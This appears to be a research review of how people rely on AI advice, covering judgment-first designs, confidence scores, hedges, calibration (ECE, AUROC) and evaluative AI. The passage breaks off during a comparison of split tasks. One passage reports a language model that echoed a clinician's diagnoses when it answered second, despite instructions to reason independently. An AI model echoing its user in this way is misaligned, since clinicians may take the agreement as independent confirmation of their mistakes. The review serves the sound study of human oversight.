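| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both settings when they made their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's prediction, but the gain over showing them the prediction immediately was only about 0.01. They would still have scored higher by copying the algorithm every time.

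Most of the improvement over people working alone appeared in participants' initial predictions, before they had seen the algorithm's prediction for the case. Revising their answers after seeing it accounted for only about 30% of the improvement for pretrial release and 25% for loans. Green and Chen think that seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases had trained participants.

Asking people for their own judgment first also did not help them tell the algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones. When they judged first, the algorithm's influence on their predictions was not significantly related to how good its own predictions were. If anything, people who thought the algorithm was more accurate had seen it do worse.

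Asking for an independent judgment first did reduce a racial disparity. When participants saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, they estimated higher risks than the algorithm for black defendants and lower risks for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. When participants made their own judgment first, the gap was 0.6 points.

A 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no anchoring when people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, and no difference in performance between people who made a prediction before seeing the advice and those who saw the advice first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* casts some doubt on that result. It reanalysed the data and found that the scores a perfectly rational decision-maker could have reached differed between the two groups, so one group may have used the advice better than the other despite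 similar raw scores.

### Veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether specialists judge differently when they form their own opinion before seeing an AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. An AI program gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after completing a provisional reading, which they could then change.

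The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The first two rows below cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

| | AI shown at once | Provisional reading first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| AI flags accepted, critical findings | 67% | 65% |
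| AI flags accepted, other findings | 76% | 65% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

When radiologists gave their own judgment first, they agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their catch rate was four points higher, but with so few radiologists, that difference is within the margin of error.

The AI was right on 94% of all findings. Even if the four-point difference is real, applying the differences in the table to 1,000 findings suggests that people who judged first would catch about two more AI errors but reject about 19 more right answers. Asking for a judgment first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

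Whether radiologists saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment made little difference to critical findings, which need immediate treatment. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into these findings, which fits the theory that people check more when more depends on the answer.

Radiologists who had made a provisional reading almost never changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI than radiologists who saw its output from the start. When they had marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other group. Recording an answer first made the disagreement visible, as intended, but most radiologists did nothing about it. The procedure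 may have anchored them to their own first answer instead of the AI's.

### Pathologists and the 25% threshold

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly advice can influence experts who have no earlier answer in front of them. They had 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the estimates with an AI program's prediction on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

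With AI, the average error in the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these and changed a right answer to a wrong one in the other 38 (7% of the 560).

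Estimates can get closer to the truth on average while more of them fall on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, if the true share of tumour cells in a sample is 24% and the threshold lies between 24% and 27%, changing an estimate from 15% to 27% reduces the error from nine points to three but makes the decision wrong. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample that has too few tumour cells, the genetic test may miss a mutation.

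The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not a rate of overreliance. People must have accepted a higher share of the AI's wrong answers. But nobody estimated the images twice without AI, and some answers would probably have crossed the threshold without AI advice because people are inconsistent.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in 280 judgments both with and without the countdown. The average error in the reversed cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried is firmer. Their average weight of advice, measured on a version that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

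Participants had made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so the experiment did not test the effect of asking for an independent judgment first. People with more experience gave the AI less weight. The AI's prediction still influenced participants when it was worse than their own earlier estimate, though less strongly.

### Order with language models

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order in which clinicians and a language model gave their diagnoses, with 70 clinicians taking part. In one group the AI went first, and in another the clinician did. In both groups, the AI then wrote a synthesis of where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

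Everett and colleagues report that accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its judgment first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The three-point difference is small for a trial of this size, but it doesn't support the idea that asking clinicians for their judgment first improves overall accuracy. These averages also don't show how many of the AI's errors clinicians caught with either order.

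The trial showed a problem that older programs did not have. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI often repeated the clinician's ideas when it answered after the clinician, although it was told to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

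An AI that has read a clinician's answer may agree with a mistake in it, and the clinician may take the agreement as independent confirmation. To avoid this, the AI has to answer without seeing the clinician's answer, and the clinician has to record an answer before seeing the AI's.

### Double work and token answers

One objection to asking people for their own judgment first is that they have to do the work twice. In the veterinary study, radiologists in both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, although individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference. Those who gave a provisional reading felt that the AI saved them less time. They rated its effect on their speed 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

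This result probably depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in any case, so recording a provisional reading takes little extra work. If an AI agent has spent hours comparing contracts, a reviewer who has to answer independently must repeat much of that work, which may take more time than the agent saved.

In interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically described forming their own view of a case and then using a language model to check it. Asking them for a judgment first would mean having them write down the view they say they already form. But people don't always work the way they describe. For example, the pilots who shut down an engine because of a message later said that such a message was not enough reason to do so.

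People may also enter a token answer to get past the screen. In the image-labelling experiment by Holstein and colleagues, some people copied the AI's label to claim a bonus for independent work. Hiding the AI's answer prevents copying, but people can still guess carelessly.

Token answers can be hard to recognise. The form in the veterinary study started with every finding marked absent and every probability at 0%, and about three quarters of the probabilities stayed at 0%. Many of those answers were surely considered, since most findings were absent, but researchers can't tell from the record which ones were. A form that starts blank would at least make people enter something.

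Researchers can check whether people are entering initial answers without much thought by comparing those answers with the answers of a group working without AI. Careless answers should be worse. In Green and Chen's experiment the initial answers were better, so there was no sign of widespread carelessness, at least in a session where participants were paid for accuracy.

### Sticking to one's own mistakes

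Committing to an answer can make people defend it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

People who just want good answers lose a lot by sticking to their first judgment, because the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. A reviewer may lose less if rejecting a right answer only leads to another look. The reviewer then spends some extra time but also stops many of the AI's errors.

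Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by never asking people to change their minds. One person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. To estimate how well this would work, the researchers combined existing answers from people who had worked without AI.

In a hypothetical example, people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. People who answer before seeing the AI's advice respond to disagreement at the rates above.

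| | Person alone | Judgment first, then advice | Second person breaks ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | 60 | 66.8 | 75 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 15 | 12 | 11.3 |
| Accuracy over all 100 cases | 75% | 78.8% | 86.3% |

The tie-breaking procedure is by far the most accurate overall, but it catches the fewest AI errors. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks again. If the first person gets it right, the second person must also get it right for the error to be caught.

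The pattern was the same but stronger in the real data. Across all ten datasets, tie-breaking was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breaking was less accurate than advice by about 12 points and less accurate than people alone by 17. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, partly because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

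A simpler remedy is to make people engage with the AI's answer before they reject it. To make sure that participants read the advice, *More Isn't Always Better* required them to select the features the AI had highlighted before giving their final answer. This step might also help people who barely look at the AI's output once they have made up their minds, as some of the veterinary radiologists seem to have done.

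### People with no view to record

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer makes little sense if they have no opinion. Forcing them to guess could do harm if they then defend the guess, and a guess that differs from the AI's answer is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

People asked for a judgment before seeing the AI's advice probably often have none, since people without AI often declined to answer in the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. A judgment-first form should therefore let people record "I don't know". That record also matters later, because a reviewer who had no view beforehand isn't providing an independent check by agreeing with the AI. If reviewers mostly answer "I don't know", the institution needs different reviewers or a different way of checking.

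### Full answers, rough predictions and lists of errors

Before seeing an AI's recommendation, a person can commit to something smaller than a full answer. Suppose an AI agent reads builders' bids to repair a school roof and recommends one. The reviewer could prepare in any of three ways before seeing which bid it chose.

| What the reviewer records | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
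| Full independent answer | Reads the bids and chooses one | Takes nearly as long as doing the job without AI |
| Rough prediction | Expects a sound bid to cost between £80,000 and £100,000 | Misses errors that leave the result within the expected range |
| List of what would count as an error | No scaffolding in the price, an expired quote, a bidder excluded without a reason | Misses errors the reviewer didn't think of |

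A full answer can reveal a disagreement with the AI about the choice of bid, the price or the reasons. It gives the reviewer more to compare than a partial answer would, but also more to defend.

A reviewer can predict a rough range for a roof repair bid in a minute or two. A recommended bid of £140,000 would then stand out immediately, but one of £95,000 that leaves out the scaffolding would not. The reviewer needs to know enough about roof repairs to set a range that excludes serious errors. Green and Chen's participants made quick predictions of this kind, in steps of ten percentage points, whereas the veterinary radiologists completed a full reading.

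A reviewer who lists possible errors doesn't commit to an answer and so has no mistaken choice to defend. Someone with no opinion about the best bid can still know that the price should include scaffolding. But the list alone won't show a disagreement with the agent, so the reviewer has to check the agent's work for each item.

None of the experiments above had people list possible errors beforehand, so the case for doing so is inferred from related results. In Kim's experiment, people were much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came with an explanation. A reviewer who writes down what to check before reading a persuasive recommendation still has that list afterwards.

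## Telling people how sure the AI is

A reviewer who can't check everything does best to check the answers most likely to be wrong. An AI system can often estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right, and many designers show that estimate to the reviewer. Ideally, reviewers would then keep accepting good advice and save their effort for the doubtful cases.

### The forms of cue and how developers produce them

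| Cue | Example | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "82% sure" | A confidence score for the answer |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | A score turned into words, or the model's own choice of words |
| Highlighting | Doubtful words marked in red | A score for each word or passage |
| Low-confidence warning | A notice on some answers only | A score and a cut-off |
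| General disclaimer | A reminder on every answer to verify it | No score |

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in three main ways. One uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, developers can compare the probabilities for A, B, C and D and treat the highest as the model's confidence. For a short free-form answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true".

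A simpler way is to prompt the model for a confidence score. The model generates this score as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may be inaccurate.

The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs name the same drug, the confidence score is 70%. This takes ten times the computing, and an error that the model makes every time gets a score of 100%.

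Highlighting usually relies on token probabilities, which can mislead readers. A model may give a word a low probability because several other words would work equally well, rather than because the statement is doubtful.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its score which answers are wrong.

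The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

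An ECE of 0 is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

The three invented models below are each right on 90 of 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
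| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% on the 90 right answers, 50% on the 10 wrong ones | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 70% on the other 20 (14 right) | 0 | 0.72 |

A reviewer who knew the second model's pattern could find every error by checking the answers marked 50%, even though the model is badly calibrated. Checking only the 20 doubtful answers from the third model, which is perfectly calibrated, would reveal at most six of its ten errors.

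Developers can often improve calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, for instance by lowering them all with a formula. If the answers stay in the same order, the AUROC doesn't change. A model can therefore become better calibrated without making errors any easier for a reviewer to find.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, but that its confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

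Two models can also report the same confidence but differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%.

### How well current models' confidence separates right from wrong

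*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve AI agents 238 questions about changes to the land, such as forest loss, with decades of raw satellite data to analyse. The agents submitted a confidence score with each answer. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Results for seven of the models are below.

| Model | Right answers in a single run | AUROC of stated confidence |
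| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 0.63 |

A score of 0.79 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence score roughly one time in five. The most accurate model did not have the most informative confidence scores, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how far a reviewer can trust its confidence scores.

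Other results from 2026 are mostly lower. When Shi and colleagues tested two models on questions about AI oversight, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68. On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller models. The paper's own system, trained specifically to estimate confidence, reached 0.88, so better scores are possible when developers have many marked examples of the task.

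An AI's stated confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones well on one kind of task but less well on another. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the AUROC, a measure of this separation, for Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.85 in one set of tests and about 0.70 and 0.67 in two others. In the first set, the paper also measured agreement among ten repeated answers. Agreement separated right from wrong better than stated confidence did for one of the four models and worse for the other three.

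Sánchez reports that AI agents from six companies stated the same confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. The agents searched a folder of financial documents for the answers, and up to a third of their answers were wrong when the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

Confidence scores from current models help identify errors, but many errors still receive high scores. Most experiments on how well people use these scores involved older systems.

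### Percentages in an early experiment

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict whether someone's income was above $50,000, based on eight facts from the 1994 US census. For each of 40 predictions, participants gave their own answer, then chose between it and the answer of a conventional statistical model. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

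People who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see the scores followed the model about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore helped people decide case by case whether to follow the model, even when they had to make that decision without seeing its answer.

But the confidence scores did not make final decisions more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the model's confidence was low, people had no better answer of their own, and when it was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Giving some participants a useful fact that the model lacked (marital status) made no significant difference.

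Only nine people did each version of the task, but the result explains why a good confidence score may not be enough. A reviewer can use the score to decide which answer to doubt, but still needs the knowledge or time to find out whether that answer is wrong. In the meal experiment, people caught few errors with the explanation designs, even though one design showed when the AI was unsure.

### First-person hedges

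Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested verbal hedges on 404 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers unchanged. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

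| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, general hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The last column is the catch rate. First-person hedges raised it by almost 15 points without increasing underreliance across the group as a whole. People without AI still caught far more errors and were faster. General hedges had a weaker effect on overall accuracy that was not statistically significant.

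In exploratory comparisons within each group, however, participants were less accurate on the AI's right answers when those answers were hedged. With a first-person hedge, accuracy on right answers was about three points lower, while the catch rate was 52.0%, compared with 43.6% without the hedge. With a general hedge, accuracy on right answers fell from 94.8% to 83.1%, while the catch rate rose from 32.8% to 48.0%.

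People would catch more errors and lose fewer right answers if the hedges discriminated better between right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and puts a first-person hedge on 200. If the hedges are random, they fall on 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones. At the rates above, people would catch about two more errors and lose about five right answers. If the hedges follow the scores of the third invented model, they fall on 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. People would then catch about five more errors and lose about four right answers.

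Hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to search the internet themselves. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. But people in that group were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges). A company that wants people to keep using its product may therefore be reluctant to add hedges. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

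The exact wording of an AI's confidence affects how often people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty confident it's", although many writers would use the two interchangeably. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" reduced reliance to 4%, so a strong enough hedge can make people discard nearly all advice, including correct advice.

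### What models know and what readers believe

Readers often have to judge a model's confidence from its ordinary prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information this loses. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own token probabilities, which participants never saw.

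The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model. Participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the answers' accuracy. The token probabilities contained usable information about the models' errors that their normal explanations did not convey.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and with low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure"). People's estimates followed the wording, as intended, but also rose with length. They were highest for long explanations, typically around 100 words, lower for short ones of 24 to 34 words, and lowest for a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence.

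Long explanations did not help people spot errors. The AUROC of people's estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, with no real evidence of a difference. A long answer can therefore undo some of the caution a hedge is meant to produce.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses in which it did. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but people's own answers to the questions were no more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found the same problem when confidence was shown as a percentage.

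### Disclaimers, highlighting and answers left unstated

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question on their own, saw advice that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again.

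One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder at the end to verify it. A third group saw words with a low token probability in red or pink. The cut-offs for the colors were log probabilities, which correspond to probabilities of about 37% and 61% if the logarithms are natural. The last group saw advice that gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion, which is closer to cognitive forcing than to a confidence cue.

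The figures below cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

| Advice | Overreliance, logic | Underreliance, logic | Overreliance, jars | Underreliance, jars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
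| Conclusion left out | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, and so did leaving out the conclusion. Underreliance appeared to rise, but not significantly. On the jar task, leaving out the conclusion was the only method that clearly reduced overreliance, but it also more than tripled underreliance. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

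Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising because a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. But the experiment used only two logic questions, the improvement was one of many comparisons (p = .04), and Skitka's "Verify" labels had no such effect.

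People's own confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had used it correctly.

### Confident errors, ignored warnings and false reassurance

Confidence cues can't flag errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Such errors are likely when the fault lies in material that the AI has no reason to doubt. *EarthRecord* altered the data from one satellite in ways that a comparison with other satellites would have revealed. The agents followed the altered data, and 53.5% of their right answers became wrong as a result. In the failed runs, the agents rarely attributed the change to the instrument. If an agent doesn't detect a fault like this, its confidence is unlikely to reflect it. An institution that uses confidence to choose which reports to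 review would miss these errors.

Warnings can also become so unreliable that people ignore them. In the third invented model, 14 of every 20 low-confidence answers are right, so 70% of warnings are false alarms. Suppose the model improves until it is right 99% of the time, but warnings still appear on 60% of its errors and on the same proportion of its right answers as before. About 160 of every 1,000 answers would then carry a warning, and only six of those would be wrong. Someone who followed up every warning would find nothing wrong 96% of the time. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing disclaimers for similar reasons, but their experiment took about ten minutes, which is too short to test this.

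An answer without a warning may seem safer than it is. In the third invented model, an error is half as likely in an unflagged answer (5%) as in an average one (10%). By the earlier formula, checking an unflagged answer is worth only half as much, so even a careful person would check less. Suppose that without warnings, a reviewer catches five of the ten errors. With warnings, the reviewer might catch 70% of the six flagged errors but only 20% of the four unflagged ones, which is still five in total. The warnings would have shifted the reviewer's attention without helping them catch more errors.

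The experiment with medical questions offers some evidence against this worry. People who saw general hedges caught 32.8% of the errors in unhedged answers, almost the same as people who saw no hedges (33.0%). People who saw first-person hedges caught 43.6%, so those hedges may have made them more careful with the unhedged answers too. But the hedges appeared on every second answer, which could make people wary of the whole system. If only one answer in fifty carried a warning, people might become less careful with the rest.

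## Showing alternatives and arguments on both sides

A low confidence score can make a reviewer doubt an answer, but the reviewer still has to work out what else the answer could be. Some designers therefore replace the single recommendation with information that helps the reviewer decide. A diagnostic program might list three possible illnesses, or give the evidence for and against each one. It might also fill in the straightforward parts of an assessment and leave the doubtful parts to the physician.

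Showing several options is meant to get people to compare them instead of just deciding whether to accept one. The options may include the right answer even when the AI would have recommended a wrong one.

### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for showing people the evidence for and against their options, using a story about two friends. Bluster always tells people what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what a person is considering and gives the evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller described the two to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Most AI advice works like Bluster, and Miller calls AI that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

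Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor then makes the diagnosis.

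An ordinary explanation supports only the recommended answer. Miller sees the same weakness in cognitive forcing, because it only delays the recommendation. Experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence on each. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, evidence that could rule out an option is more useful than a list of options alone.

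Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore this evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. Miller intends the proposal for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An early test bore out the first of these worries. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simple statistical model. The evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against, but saw no recommendation.

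That group had the worst average score, with a squared error of 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. (Answering "50%" every time gives 0.250.) The differences were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person give a noisy measure. Only 63% of the group opened both kinds of evidence for every case. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and others from the same year, in which evidence without a recommendation did improve decisions about house prices. Their program displayed some of the evidence from the start, which may be why people used it.

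In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of them. Simulated help from GPT-4 was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the types of help, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present.

The measure comes from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts and F the share of false themes. Z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. Then

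sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Compared with working alone, seeing a recommendation lowered people's threshold for accepting a theme by 0.19, meaning that they accepted themes on weaker evidence. A recommendation with an explanation lowered the threshold by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero.

A person with a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, accepts 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Such a shift, lowering the threshold by 0.34, raises those figures to 37% and 9%. False acceptances nearly double, but overall accuracy doesn't reveal this because the person also accepts more real themes.

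When people could explore other interpretations but also saw a recommendation, their threshold still fell by 0.21, so adding alternatives didn't undo the recommendation's effect. The threshold fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.09 with evidence alone. All three estimates have a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between those last two could be due to chance, which weakens the case for withholding the recommendation. Evidence alone also took people longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation.

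### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the effect of showing people arguments on both sides of questions that most can't answer unaided. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of the four, and participants knew that the model was usually right. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

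The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%. But participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. On average, the odds they gave it roughly tripled, compared with about a fivefold rise in the other group. These participants were also significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions it got right.

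Across both groups, participants corrected the model's error in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). If the two groups did equally well where the model was right, the four-point difference in overall accuracy comes entirely from the quarter of questions where the model was wrong. Participants would then have corrected about 46% of its errors with the arguments and 30% without them. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time across all questions, so the arguments may have reduced the harm done by wrong advice without eliminating it.

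Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Participants would find fewer contradictions in the replies of a more consistent model.

The second study gave people much more time to check. For each of 48 questions, 106 paid freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong, though by less in those cases. The same happened among participants who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

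Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One of their translation questions shows how this could happen. The two candidate Lojban sentences differed in a single word, but GPT-4's answer also explained the parts they shared. Someone who looked up those parts would find GPT-4 reliable but learn nothing about which sentence was better.

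Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list made no difference to how many of GPT-4's errors they caught, and overall accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions would help a non-expert. Ten other people who researched the original questions without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 freelancers.

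### Candidate answers and split tasks

Shi and colleagues' study of AI oversight, which covered 35,613 judgments, had less encouraging results. Some raters chose among up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. When a task was split into smaller questions, the model answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Form of help | Overall accuracy, unaided → with help | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
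| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Split task | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Split tasks improved overall accuracy, but they could still leave a reviewer worse off. Per 100 questions, raters answered about seven more correctly where the model was right and about five fewer where it was wrong. If missing a model error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right answer, split tasks did more harm than good. On detailed but unsafe plans for household robots, raters judged them correctly 89.7% of the time unaided, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split tasks.

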